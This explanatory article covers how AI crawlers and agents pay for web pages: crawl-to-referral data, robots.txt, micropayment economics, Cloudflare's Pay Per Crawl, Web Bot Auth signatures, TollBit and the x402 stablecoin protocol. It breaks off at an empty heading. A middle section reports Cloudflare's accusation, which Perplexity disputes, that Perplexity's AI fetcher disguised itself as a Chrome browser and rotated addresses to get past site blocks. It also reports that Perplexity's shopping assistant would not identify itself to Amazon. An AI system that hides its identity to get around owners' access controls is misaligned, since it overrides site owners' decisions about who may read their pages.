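# How AI Agents Pay for Web Content: Pay-per-Crawl, HTTP 402 and Machine Micropayments

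## Why would an AI system pay to read a web page?

Paid machine access to the web means charging software, instead of people, for reading web pages. Crawlers and agents do most of this reading. A crawler fetches pages in bulk to build a search index, train a model or answer questions. An agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf and may fetch a page during a task, such as a timetable while planning a trip. For most of the web's history, both read for free. Since 2025, some site owners have put their pages behind a gateway, a service that admits, charges or refuses each automated request. Several companies now offer ways for a program to pay a cent or less inside an ordinary web request.

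Cloudflare, an infrastructure company whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, sells one of these gateways and publishes most of the public data on crawling. Many of the figures that publishers cite against AI companies therefore come from a firm that profits when publishers charge those companies.

### The old exchange

Search engines sent visitors to websites in exchange for copying their pages. A search company's crawler copied a page into an index. Someone who typed a query saw the title and a line or two of text, and had to click through for the rest. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025) lists what the site gained from the visit as advertising, subscriptions and the pleasure of having readers. Nobody negotiated a price or needed to, since a search crawler would fetch a site's content only a couple of times, or less, for each visitor it sent, according to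 Belson and Rhea in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*.

An AI answer breaks this chain at the click. The company behind the model still fetches the page, but the user gets the substance in the answer and often has no reason to open the original. Google now does this on its own results page with AI Overviews, which it places above the links. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare's 2026 review of the market, that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories of site. That figure is the worst case, not the average, and a fall in visits alone doesn't prove that AI answers caused it.

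The usual measure of the imbalance is the crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visitor it sends back. The *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) from SEOmator, which sells search-optimisation tools, gives the monthly ratios from Cloudflare's public data service, Radar.

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 1–30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 111:1 | 295:1 | 4,049:1 |
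| OpenAI | 1,308:1 | 255:1 | 782:1 |
| Anthropic | 47,778:1 | 1,913:1 | 484:1 |
| Google | 3.7:1 | 3.8:1 | 3.8:1 |
| Mistral | 22:1 | 29,943:1 | no referrals counted |

Anthropic's crawl-to-referral ratio fell about 99-fold in nine months, which SEOmator attributes to Anthropic's assistant, Claude, sending more readers to its sources. Perplexity's ratio rose 36-fold because its crawling grew much faster than its referrals. The five-figure ratios from 2025 are no longer current.

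The October figure for OpenAI is probably far too high. Cloudflare counts a referral only when the visitor's browser sends a Referer header, a line in the request that names the site the click came from. Belson and Rhea acknowledged from the start that clicks in Claude's app don't carry this header and that other companies' apps probably behave the same way. They said the ratios may therefore overstate the imbalance by an unknown amount. In October 2026, ChatGPT's links largely stopped passing the header too. SEOmator saw the change on its own site by tracking visits through a tag that ChatGPT adds to the addresses it links to. Tagged visits rose 48% from September to October, but the share with a header fell from about half to almost none. Over the same weeks, OpenAI's weekly ratio on Radar rose from 361:1 to 1,995:1.

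*Everyone Is Quoting the Same Number and Getting Different Answers* (Forrester, 2026) lists seven crawl-to-refer ratios for Anthropic, ranging from 70,900:1 to 2,237:1. All were attributed to Cloudflare and published within about thirteen months, but some covered a week and others a quarter. The sample of sites matters too. In October, Claude had more than twice ChatGPT's share of referrals across Cloudflare's network, yet ChatGPT sent SEOmator's site about 87 times as many visits as Claude did. The formula also combines all of a company's crawlers, including those that gather training data and cannot refer visitors. PPC Land objects that this judges training crawlers on a task they were not built to do.

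Google's steady 3.8:1 ratio can also hide a loss of visitors. If Google crawls a fifth less and sends a publisher a fifth fewer visitors, the ratio stays the same. The ratio is decent evidence that AI companies return far fewer visitors per page crawled than search engines do, but poor evidence of what a page is worth.

### Three reasons for a visit

Lee and Payne, in *Unmasking the crawls with Attribution Business Insights*, sort AI crawlers by what their operators do with the page. Search crawlers update an index that an AI system consults. Training crawlers collect text to train the next model. Agents fetch a page because a user has just asked for something. The operators' reasons to pay differ a good deal. Few of the prices are public, so what follows is mostly reasoning from incentives.

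Sites have a reason to let search crawlers in free because search engines send them visitors. Google supplied 91% of the referrals that Cloudflare counted in October, and a publisher who charged Google would risk losing most of its search audience. A search operator may well pay, however, to learn when pages change. Cloudflare estimates, according to PPC Land, that more than half of the crawling by bots it considers legitimate re-fetches pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Cloudflare's chief executive said that OpenAI already pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages change, as Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*.

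Training is nearly the reverse. The site gets no visitor, so its owner has the strongest reason to refuse or charge. But one ordinary page among billions changes a model very little, and the operator can usually find another much like it. AI companies do negotiate for large archives of material their models lack, and Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Training therefore favours a contract for the whole archive over a price on each page.

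Paying per page makes most sense when an agent needs a particular page right now. If a user wants a supplier's current terms before placing a large order, a cent is a negligible price for the page that states them, but it is too much if other pages carry the same information for free. The page's value depends on the task, and the agent, or whoever started it, has some idea what the task is worth.

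These fetches are still a small part of the traffic. In SEOmator's October figures, user-triggered fetches made up 3.9% of AI-bot requests, up from 2.2% in January, and search made up 11.6%, up from 2.6%. Training accounted for 43.8%, and crawlers with mixed purposes for another 39.2%. According to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), some of the change may be an artefact, because Cloudflare changed the labels on this series twice between July and October.

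Crawlers that serve more than one purpose are hard to price. Google uses one crawler for both search and AI products, so a site owner can't admit it for search and charge it for AI use. According to Southern, Cloudflare's chief executive expects that sites may charge agents less when they state their purpose.

### robots.txt is only a request

Site owners have had a way to state preferences about crawlers since 1994. It is a plain text file, robots.txt, at a fixed address on the site. An owner who wants to keep OpenAI's training crawler out and let its search crawler in would write:

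```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

A well-behaved crawler first fetches a site's robots.txt file and avoids the paths it rules out for that crawler. The server doesn't enforce these rules, so it still delivers the page if a programmer leaves out this step or gives the crawler another name. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) calls this an honor system that suited search crawlers because their operators and the sites both benefited. When the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's technical standards, formalised robots.txt in 2022, it stated that the rules are not a form of access authorization.

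Many site owners use robots.txt anyway, and they set different rules for different purposes. Cloudflare's scan of 4,367 robots.txt files from leading sites on October 26, 2026 found that 639 disallowed GPTBot in whole or in part and 363 allowed it, while 292 disallowed OAI-SearchBot and 332 allowed it. AI systems don't always comply with these rules. PPC Land reports that TollBit, another seller of gateways, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that site owners had disallowed.

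The file also has no place for a price. A publisher who wants to charge needs a way to withhold the page until payment arrives, which the gateway provides.

### Why people would not pay by the page

Publishers have long tried to sell web pages for a few cents each, mostly without success. The obvious explanation is the cost of processing the payments. A typical American card fee for an online sale is about 2.9% plus a fixed 30 cents. That comes to 59 cents on a ten-dollar purchase, which a shop can afford, but on a five-cent article the fixed part alone is six times the price.

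This can't fully explain why micropayments failed, because a seller can combine small charges into one card payment of a few dollars. Princeton CITP's *The Future of News* makes this point and offers a simpler explanation, which is that people hate micropayments.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who also worked on early ideas for digital money, had tried to say why. On his blog, Unenumerated (2006), he describes "mental transaction costs" as the hassle of turning what one knows and wants into a decision to buy. The fuller argument is in a paper he presented in 1999. There Szabo, in *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs*, assumes that the payment system itself costs nothing and asks what limit on small prices remains. He finds three sources of cost to the buyer:

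- Buyers don't know what their income and spending will be, so they can't tell what a stream of small charges will crowd out later.
- They can't observe the quality of the thing before they pay. This is acute for an article, since reading enough to judge it is most of what the buyer was going to pay for.
- Even with the budget and the quality settled, they have to weigh this purchase against everything else they might buy.

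None of these shrinks as the price falls. Comparing many cheap goods can take more effort than the goods are worth, and then it makes sense to sell them as a bundle.

The writer Clay Shirky took up the argument in essays of 2000 and 2003. In the passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *An argument why micropayments for Internet content will never work* (2003), Shirky argues that the act of buying itself burdens readers, however small the sum. Advocates of micropayments thought the price drove readers away, so a low enough price would keep them. In the earlier essay, Shirky argues that a purchase can't be both important enough to need a decision and so trivial that the decision is automatic.

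In *The case against micropayments* (2003), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues that sellers usually earn more from bundles than from separate items. To take invented numbers, suppose one reader values a sports story at 8 cents and a political story at 2 cents, and a second reader has the opposite tastes. At 8 cents a story, the publisher sells one story to each reader and earns 16 cents. If it sells the two stories together for 10 cents, both readers buy the bundle and it earns 20 cents.

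Buyers also prefer flat rates, even when they cost more. Odlyzko describes an AOL subscriber in the 1990s who complained that hourly billing cheated her. AOL's chief executive told her that she used the service so little that the flat rate of $19.95 a month would cost her more, but she didn't care. As a rule of thumb, moving from metered to flat pricing raises usage by 50 to 200%. In a trial, the publisher Elsevier also found that charging for each research article made readers hold back or worry about their budgets.

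Odlyzko's forecast was about micropayments in which value changes hands at the moment of the transaction. His definition excluded systems like an electricity meter, which counts tiny amounts and produces one bill at the end of the month. Some machine payment systems work more like the meter, so the forecast may not apply to them.

### What software removes and what it moves

The fixed card fee is the easiest obstacle to get around. Programs can run up an account and settle in batches, or they can pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency. The advantage of stablecoins over batching is less certain than their sellers suggest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers who mostly work on such systems, concludes that their field still has to quantify the benefit for agent payments, beyond showing that the payments work.

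A program also doesn't get irritated by metered charges or bored comparing forty offers. But it does use computing power, and if a model reasons at length about whether to buy a one-cent page, the reasoning can easily cost more than the page. This is Szabo's problem again, with computing costs in place of a person's mental effort.

When an agent does the buying, two of Szabo's three costs take a different form. Users who were unsure how much they would spend must now decide how large an allowance to give the agent, meaning the total it may spend before it must stop or ask. Szabo had considered a similar arrangement, a charge per unit with a fixed ceiling, as on a phone card. The ceiling protects the rest of the budget, but buyers can still run out of what they are buying. Judging an unseen page is no easier for an agent, which also has to pay before it reads. Users also have to tell the agent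 what they want and check what it did, which replaces the effort of deciding on each purchase.

Szabo doubted that "intelligent agents" could cure mental transaction costs, as people were already proposing in the 1990s. He argued that someone other than the customer programs the agent, so the customer can't easily tell whose interests it serves. Finding out might take at least as much work as reading the full statement of charges. He also thought that software could not judge quality or personal taste for the vast majority of goods. Language models have weakened that second objection a lot, since they can read a summary and estimate whether the full page will help, but the first is about as strong as it was then.

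Odlyzko's point about bundles also applies to AI buyers, because it is based on sellers' revenue and doesn't depend on buyers' psychology. If an AI company wants ten thousand articles from one newspaper, a subscription may be better for both.

### A status code without a payment system

The web's designers allowed for charging. Every reply from a web server carries a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page, and code 402 means "Payment Required". It dates from the early 1990s, when Tim Berners-Lee and his colleagues were writing the first descriptions of HTTP, the protocol that carries web requests. In their version, the server would list the charging schemes it accepted, and the client could then repeat the request with a header identifying whom to charge.

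The 1997 specification of HTTP/1.1 dropped the payment procedure but kept the 402 code, reserving it for future use. The 2022 revision still reserves it. Browsers had no common way to pay, and servers had no agreed format for stating a price. The code went mostly unused until 2025, when Cloudflare adopted it for its Pay Per Crawl product and Coinbase built an open protocol, x402, around it. In x402, the client resends its request with a payment attached, as Berners-Lee's group had described.

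## How does a pay-per-crawl gateway charge a crawler?

Cloudflare launched its Pay Per Crawl gateway in private beta on July 1, 2025. Requests for its customers' pages already pass through its network, so it can hold a page back until a crawler agrees to pay. As Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) explains, the site owner picks one of three settings for each crawler:

- **Allow:** the crawler reads for free.
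- **Charge:** the crawler pays the site's price for each page.
- **Block:** the crawler gets nothing and has no option to pay.

A newspaper that already has a contract with one AI company could let that company's crawler in for free and charge the rest. It has to charge them all the same price, according to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl FAQ*. At launch, each site owner set one flat price for the whole site. Owners can now make chosen pages free, such as the home page, and Cloudflare's *Glossary* describes an option in which the site's own server supplies the price. The robots.txt file and the site map are always free.

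### Proving who is asking

A crawler normally gives its name in the user-agent string, a line of text in each request. The sender can write anything there, so anyone can use the name of OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. If a gateway billed by that name, OpenAI could be charged for someone else's crawling, and if a site let GPTBot in for free, any crawler using the name would get in free too. Pay Per Crawl therefore identifies crawlers by a cryptographic signature, using the proposed standard Web Bot Auth.

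The crawler's operator first generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key in a file on the web. It then registers the file's address and the crawler's name with Cloudflare. The crawler signs each request with the private key, and Cloudflare checks the signature against the public key. An impostor without the private key can't produce a valid signature.

A signed request that includes an offer to pay looks roughly like this, with the long values left out:

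```
GET /harbour-report.html
Signature-Agent: "https://crawler.example"
crawler-max-price: USD 0.02
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent"
  "crawler-max-price");created=...;expires=...;
  keyid="...";nonce="...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:...:
```

The brackets after `sig1` list what the signature covers, here the site's domain, the operator's address and the price offer. If someone alters any of these in transit, the signature check fails. *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) records that Cloudflare has required the price to be on this list since December 2025. Without that rule, someone who intercepted a request could raise the offer without invalidating the signature. The expiry time limits how long the signature works, which is an hour in Cloudflare's published example. The nonce is a one-time value that helps a gateway recognise a copied request.

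Web Bot Auth isn't yet a finished standard. According to *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), a proposal for a related system, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force adopted it as a standards-track document on September 1, 2026. The draft covers identity but not permission or purpose. An operator can add a signed statement of purpose, but Chowdhury points out that the signature proves only who made the statement, not that it is true. An operator could declare that its crawler is collecting pages for search and then use them for training.

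Identity is also harder to establish when one company runs agents for thousands of others. The signature may then identify the platform, but the site owner wants to know which business is using it. In *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare's July 2026 post on AI traffic, Lee and Becker propose that platforms name that business in an additional header.

### Agreeing on a price

Suppose a crawler doesn't know that a page costs one cent. It sends a signed request with no offer, and the gateway answers with code 402 and the header `crawler-price: USD 0.01`. If the crawler accepts the price, it sends a second request with `crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01` and receives the page.

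The crawler can save a step by sending its limit at the start, as in the signed request above. Its limit is two cents and the page costs one, so the gateway delivers the page at once with a receipt:

```
HTTP 200 OK
crawler-charged: USD 0.01
```

A crawler's request can include either an exact price or a maximum, but not both. If the site's price is within the crawler's maximum, the crawler pays the site's price. If the site's price is higher, the gateway returns an HTTP 402 response that states the price.

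If the crawler fetches 50,000 such pages in a day, it owes $500, although its limit would have allowed $1,000. Asking the price of every page first would have taken 100,000 requests. The risk in sending a limit is that the owner may raise the price. If the price doubles overnight, the crawler automatically pays $1,000 for the next day's 50,000 pages. If it sent an exact price instead, it would get a 402 and have to decide whether to pay the new price.

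Each fetch costs money, even if the page hasn't changed since the last fetch. A crawler that returned to the same 50,000 pages the next day would owe another $500. Cloudflare estimates that more than half of legitimate crawling re-fetches unchanged pages, which suggests that operators who pay by the fetch could waste a lot of money. They therefore have a good reason to keep copies and to pay for notice of changes.

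Not every refusal is about the price. Since December 2025, refusals have carried an error code that the crawler's software can act on. Cloudflare's *Error codes* lists eleven, including these:

| Problem | Web status code | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| The request has no price offer | 402 | Add one |
| The maximum offer is below the price | 402 | Offer more or skip the page |
| The signature is missing or incomplete | 400 | Sign the request properly |
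| The payment fails | 403 | Check the billing settings |
| The site owner has blocked the crawler | 403 | Nothing through the gateway |

### From receipts to an invoice

Cloudflare records a charge for each page it delivers under a price offer, then adds up the charges and bills the crawler's operator later. It acts as merchant of record, the company that formally makes the sale and handles the payment, so a small publisher doesn't have to open an account with every AI company. Cloudflare sends invoices through Stripe, a payment processor, and publishers receive monthly payouts, according to Cloudflare's *Manage payouts*.

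Combining page charges into one bill resembles metered billing for electricity, which Odlyzko excluded from his forecast about micropayments. At the typical card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, a single $500 payment for 50,000 one-cent pages costs $14.80 to process. Processing a separate card payment for each page would cost about $15,000.

The running total is less convenient for both sides. Cloudflare's *Connect Stripe* says crawler operators must set and enforce their own spending limits, and *Crawl pages* advises them to save every `crawler-charged` value as a record of what they owe. Publishers have to ask Cloudflare for their accrued balance because the dashboard doesn't show it, and they aren't eligible for a payout until it reaches a minimum amount.

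### When "charge" means "block"

A crawler can't buy a page unless its operator has a billing arrangement with Cloudflare. Without one, a crawler that the site owner has set to Charge receives a 402 and no content. Cloudflare acknowledges that this works like a block, except that the 402 signals to the operator that a deal might be possible. A publisher who sets every AI crawler to Charge therefore blocks all those whose operators haven't enrolled.

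Cloudflare applies a site's firewall and bot-blocking rules before Pay Per Crawl, so a publisher with an old rule against a crawler could unknowingly block it even when its operator is willing to pay.

Some 402 replies have no payment system behind them. Cloudflare lets any customer on a paid plan block a crawler with a 402 and a message, such as an email address for licensing enquiries. *The next step for content creators in working with AI bots* reports over a billion 402 replies on an average day in 2025. A 402 refuses the request, so this count is little evidence of sales.

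### Crawlers that hide who they are

A crawler can also avoid the charge by pretending to be a person's browser. If it is caught, it is no worse off than a crawler that openly refuses to pay. The gateway can therefore charge only the bots it detects. Cloudflare explains that the AI crawler controls on its free plan rely on user-agent strings, which catches well-known crawlers that identify themselves. More thorough detection requires a paid plan.

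In August 2025, a month after launching Pay Per Crawl, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of this kind of disguise. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe a test on newly bought domains that no search engine had indexed. They disallowed all bots in robots.txt and added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared crawlers. When they asked Perplexity about the domains, it still gave details of their content.

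Corral and colleagues report that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived from a client that looked like Chrome on a Mac. This client used internet addresses outside Perplexity's published range and changed them when sites blocked it. By the researchers' estimate, it made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler. When they blocked the disguised client, Perplexity's answers became less specific. ChatGPT stopped crawling when it met the same restrictions. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic.

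Search Engine Land's *AI search fight* reports that Perplexity described these as real-time fetches for its users, comparable to what a browser does. Perplexity also denied that the disguised traffic was its own. A copy of a Verge article, thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*, quotes the company attributing those 3 to 6 million requests to BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that it said it used only occasionally. Contrary Research quotes Perplexity accusing Cloudflare of a "basic traffic analysis failure".

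Perplexity is right that the test involved user requests: Cloudflare's staff had to ask a question to trigger a fetch, so the test doesn't show that Perplexity was disguising bulk crawling. But a user's question doesn't explain why a client would pose as Chrome after the site had refused the declared crawler. The BrowserBase explanation mainly challenges the traffic estimate, which depends on Cloudflare's method of recognising the client. It does less to explain how the contents of the test sites reached Perplexity's answers. For a site that wants to charge, fetches for users may be the most valuable ones to identify.

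A later court case tested whether a website can use anti-hacking law against an agent that doesn't identify itself. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a user's password-protected Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the store, but Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

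A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit vacated it on August 4, holding that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its federal claim because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* quotes the judges calling Perplexity's assistant "a tool, not a person". EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that the judges reached the same conclusion under California law and sent the case back for further proceedings.

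The ruling may not protect a crawler that runs on an AI company's own servers, because the judges relied on the fact that users reached Amazon through their own computers. The judges also did not decide that Amazon must serve the assistant if Amazon can detect it. But while the ruling stands, websites in the Ninth Circuit can't count on this law to make a browser agent identify itself, so they still have to detect it.

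### Search, agent and training traffic

Even when a crawler gives its real name, a site owner can't tell from the name why it has come. In July 2026, Cloudflare gave all its customers separate controls for search, agent and training traffic. If a bot serves more than one purpose, Cloudflare tracks it under each.

Cloudflare also changed what Verified status does for a bot. The status is for bots that represent themselves honestly and don't abuse their access. Verified bots used to get in by default. Now the status only makes them eligible, and whether a bot gets in depends on the site's settings for that type of traffic. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default.

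Lee and Becker announced new defaults for September 15. On newly added domains, Cloudflare would block training and agent traffic on pages with ads but allow search traffic. It reasoned that an ad shows the owner wants a person to see the page. Crawlers that combined search with training would have to satisfy both settings, so a site that blocked training would also block Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's search crawlers. For many sites, that would have meant losing most of their search visitors.

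Cloudflare softened the plan before it took effect. In August it introduced Bot Preference Sync, which writes a site's dashboard choices into its robots.txt file. Relevant Audience reports that new domains whose owners say they earn money from advertising now disallow training by default, while all other new domains start with no blocks. On September 15, Cloudflare added a matching setting, Disallow AI Training, for all customers. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the setting as part of a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, and labels those companies' combined crawlers "Accountable".

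Under this setting, the three companies' crawlers can still fetch pages for search, but are asked in robots.txt not to use them for training. Cloudflare blocks all other training crawlers, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026). Google and Apple already honour such opt-outs, and Microsoft aims for Bing to support the robots.txt rule from early 2027. An owner can still choose the stricter Block setting, which now blocks the combined crawlers entirely, so the site also loses the search traffic they bring.

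The compromise protects search visits, but it treats companies unevenly. OpenAI has a separate training crawler, which Cloudflare can stop at the gateway. Google uses one crawler for both search and training, so it receives the page, and the owner has to trust Google not to train on it. Lee and Becker had urged companies to use separate crawlers, and this exception gives them less reason to do so.

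None of the four training settings includes a price. Cloudflare is separately developing other ways to charge. One is the Monetization Gateway, which charges agents for each request and is in closed beta, according to Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*. Another is a system based on reported use. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced its beta on September 30.

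### TollBit's separate entrance

To use TollBit's gateway, the owner of example.com sets up tollbit.example.com and adds a rule to the network that delivers the site's pages. The rule compares each visitor's user-agent string with a list of known bots and redirects any match to the new address. There, TollBit asks for a token, a short signed message that authorises the request. A bot without a token sees a paywall page that explains how to get one. If the token is valid, TollBit fetches the page from the publisher and returns the text without ads or layout code, so the bot never reaches the main site.

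The AI company creates the token with a key from its TollBit account. According to TollBit's documentation, a token for buying content specifies the page, the crawler, the licence the company accepts and the most it will pay. TollBit checks the crawler's name in the token and ignores the unsigned name in the request. It returns a 402 if the price is above the limit and a 403 if the licence isn't valid. Each of these tokens works once, and TollBit charges only if it delivers the page.

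TollBit's maximum price works much like Cloudflare's `crawler-max-price`, but TollBit also ties each purchase to a licence. It lets registered crawlers index pages or check them for changes for free, and charges when a company takes the full content to use in an answer or display to readers. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl charges for each fetch, regardless of how the page will be used. TollBit also lets publishers vary the price by section. In the example from TollBit's *Bot Deterrence*, pages cost a tenth of a cent by default and half a cent in the sports section. Publishers keep the full price they set, and the AI company pays TollBit a fee on top.

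The redirect depends on bots identifying themselves truthfully. TollBit's *Publisher FAQs* say that the company focuses on large bots that identify themselves and relies on partner security firms to find the others. TollBit generally updates its list every quarter, and publishers then have to update their own rules, so a new crawler could read for free for months even if it identifies itself.

Both gateways also require publishers to send bot traffic through an outside company. Chowdhury proposes instead that the publisher's own server check Web Bot Auth signatures, return prices and issue signed receipts. His prototype added only 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds to each request. The publisher would still need an outside settlement service to collect the money.

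## How does an agent pay without an account?

An AI company that plans to fetch millions of pages can register for Pay Per Crawl once. An agent may need a single page mid-task from a seller it has never dealt with, with nobody available to fill in a form. VAR/LOG/CZ's *Cloudflare Monetization Gateway* (2026) describes the same obstacle for APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data or work from each other. The customer has to register, get an access key and enter card details before metered billing can start.

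Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, released the x402 protocol in May 2025 to let agents pay without an account. The payment comes with the request, so the seller can deliver the page without knowing who the buyer is. The Linux Foundation, which looks after many open software projects, now hosts the protocol, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026).

### A one-cent purchase, step by step

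Suppose an agent is planning a sailing trip and needs a tide table that costs one cent. It sends an ordinary request for the page, and the server replies with code 402 and its payment terms. In the format given by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, the terms would look roughly like this:

```
{ "scheme": "exact",
  "network": "base",
  "asset": "<address of the USDC contract>",
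  "payTo": "<the seller's wallet address>",
  "maxAmountRequired": 10000,
  "resource": "https://example.com/tides",
  "maxTimeoutSeconds": 60 }
```

The seller wants payment in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, on Base. Base is Coinbase's blockchain, a public ledger of transfers. USDC is counted in millionths of a dollar, so 10,000 units make one cent. `exact` means the buyer pays precisely the stated price.

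The agent's software then writes out a transfer and signs it with the private key of the agent's wallet:

```
{ "from": "<the buyer's wallet address>",
  "to": "<the seller's wallet address>",
  "value": 10000,
  "validAfter": <start time>,
  "validBefore": <end time>,
  "nonce": "<a random one-time value>" }
```

No money has moved yet. Like a cheque, the signed message specifies a payee, an amount and a validity period, which is 106 seconds in Wang and colleagues' example. Its format comes from EIP-3009, a standard for tokens on Ethereum and compatible blockchains such as Base. Under EIP-3009, someone other than the buyer can submit the signed transfer to the ledger, but changing the amount or the payee would invalidate the signature. The nonce prevents the same transfer from going through twice, because the USDC contract, the program on the ledger that tracks USDC balances, records each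 nonce it has used and rejects a repeat.

The agent now sends its original request again, with the signed message in a header. Early x402 software calls this header `X-PAYMENT`, and newer systems call it `PAYMENT-SIGNATURE`. Most sellers don't deal with the blockchain themselves. Their server forwards the message and the payment terms to a facilitator, which checks that:

- the signature is valid and hasn't expired
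- the payee and amount match the seller's terms
- the buyer's wallet holds enough USDC.

If the message passes, the server prepares the page and the facilitator submits the transfer to Base. The cent goes from the buyer's wallet to the seller's without passing through an account at the facilitator. Once the ledger confirms the transfer, the facilitator returns the transaction's reference, and the server sends the tide table with a `PAYMENT-RESPONSE` header, which serves as the receipt. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a similar one-cent purchase from a weather service, in which the whole exchange takes a few seconds.

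### The network fee and the missing account

Every blockchain transfer has a network fee, called gas on Ethereum-compatible chains. In x402, the facilitator submits the transfer and pays the fee, so the buyer needs only USDC, not the separate currency used to pay fees.

The fee is small, but it can be a large share of a very small purchase. Wang and colleagues examined more than 119 million x402-related transactions on Base and another blockchain, Solana, and found that settlement attempts had cost about $202,000 in fees. That is roughly 0.17 cents each, or 17% of a one-cent sale. The average fee is more than the lowest price that Cloudflare's new payment gateway accepts, a tenth of a cent. In *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, Cloudflare's Lohe, Ridgely and Papper call the fees on stablecoin payments negligible, which is true compared with a card's fixed 30 cents. But a facilitator can't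 keep covering them on very cheap pages unless it earns money some other way.

The buyer needs no account because, as Lohe and colleagues put it, "the payment itself is the credential." Sellers normally use an account to recognise a customer and to collect money later. If the money arrives with the request, the seller doesn't need to do either. Sellers who want to identify the buyer can also require a Web Bot Auth signature.

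Someone still has to open and fund the agent's wallet, which usually involves an account with an exchange or a wallet provider. With x402, the agent therefore uses one source of funds for all sellers instead of an account with each. The owner also has to decide how much the agent may spend, but InfoQ points out that the controls on Cloudflare's planned wallets limit single payments, not sequences of them. The payments don't carry a name, but the ledger is public, so anyone who learns which wallet belongs to an agent can see which sellers it has paid.

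### Paying now, up to a limit, or later

The `exact` scheme works for a tide table because the seller knows the price in advance. A seller that generates images or converts documents may not know its costs until it has finished. For these cases, x402 has the `upto` scheme. The buyer signs a maximum and, according to Cloudflare's developer documentation, the seller sets the actual charge at settlement. Lohe and colleagues give the example of an image generator that charges up to $2, depending on the computing power it uses.

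The buyer has to trust the seller to measure usage accurately, since the signature permits any charge up to the limit. Few sellers use this scheme, `upto`, so far. In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a Coinbase registry of 24,875 paid resources and found that only 39, from eight merchants, offered it.

Ling and colleagues also prove a limit on how well a seller of AI-written answers can set such a charge. Many models produce long hidden reasoning before a short answer. The seller pays for the computing behind both, but the buyer sees only the answer. Suppose the same answer costs the seller 1 cent when the reasoning is short and 9 cents when it is long. If the price depends only on the visible answer, it must be the same in both cases. The seller can lose 8 cents on a sale if the price is 1 cent, while some buyers pay nine times what their answer cost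 to produce if it is 9 cents. The best compromise is 3 cents, which is three times the lower cost and a third of the higher one.

In general, if the hidden reasoning can be Θ times as long as the answer, any such price will be wrong by a factor of at least √(1+Θ) for either the buyer or the seller. In the example, Θ is 8, which gives the factor of 3. This minimum doesn't apply if the seller also charges for the reasoning, but then the buyer pays for something it can't see.

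If a crawler buys 50,000 one-cent pages through the `exact` scheme, the ledger has to process 50,000 transfers. At the average fee, these cost about $85 in total, compared with $14.80 to process a single $500 card payment. The crawler may also have to wait for settlement on every page, and its operator has to reconcile 50,000 entries.

In September 2025, Allen, Whiteside and colleagues proposed a `deferred` scheme for such buyers in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*. The server's 402 reply offers deferred payment and links to the terms. The crawler repeats its request with a commitment to pay, signed with its Web Bot Auth key. The server checks the signature and delivers the page with a receipt, without using a blockchain. The seller adds up the commitments and collects the total later by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. At the time, Cloudflare's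 Pay Per Crawl beta charged crawlers once at the end of each day. According to Allen and colleagues, crawlers want deferred payment because it leaves time to sort out disputes before money moves, and because one payment is easier to account for than thousands.

Deferred payment, however, requires an account again. The server has to match each signature to a customer it can bill, and the seller gives that customer credit until the customer pays. That is reasonable for a large AI company's crawler, but risky for an unknown agent that may no longer exist by the end of the day.

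A deposit avoids the credit risk. OKX, another cryptocurrency exchange, documents a system in which the buyer first locks some money on the ledger. With each purchase, the buyer signs a new running total, such as 37 cents so far, and the seller keeps only the latest one. The seller can submit that total to the ledger at any time to collect what it has earned, and the rest of the deposit goes back to the buyer. Fifty thousand purchases would need one deposit and one settlement. But the buyer has to tie up money with a particular seller, which makes sense only if the buyer expects to come back often.

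### L402 and the Machine Payments Protocol

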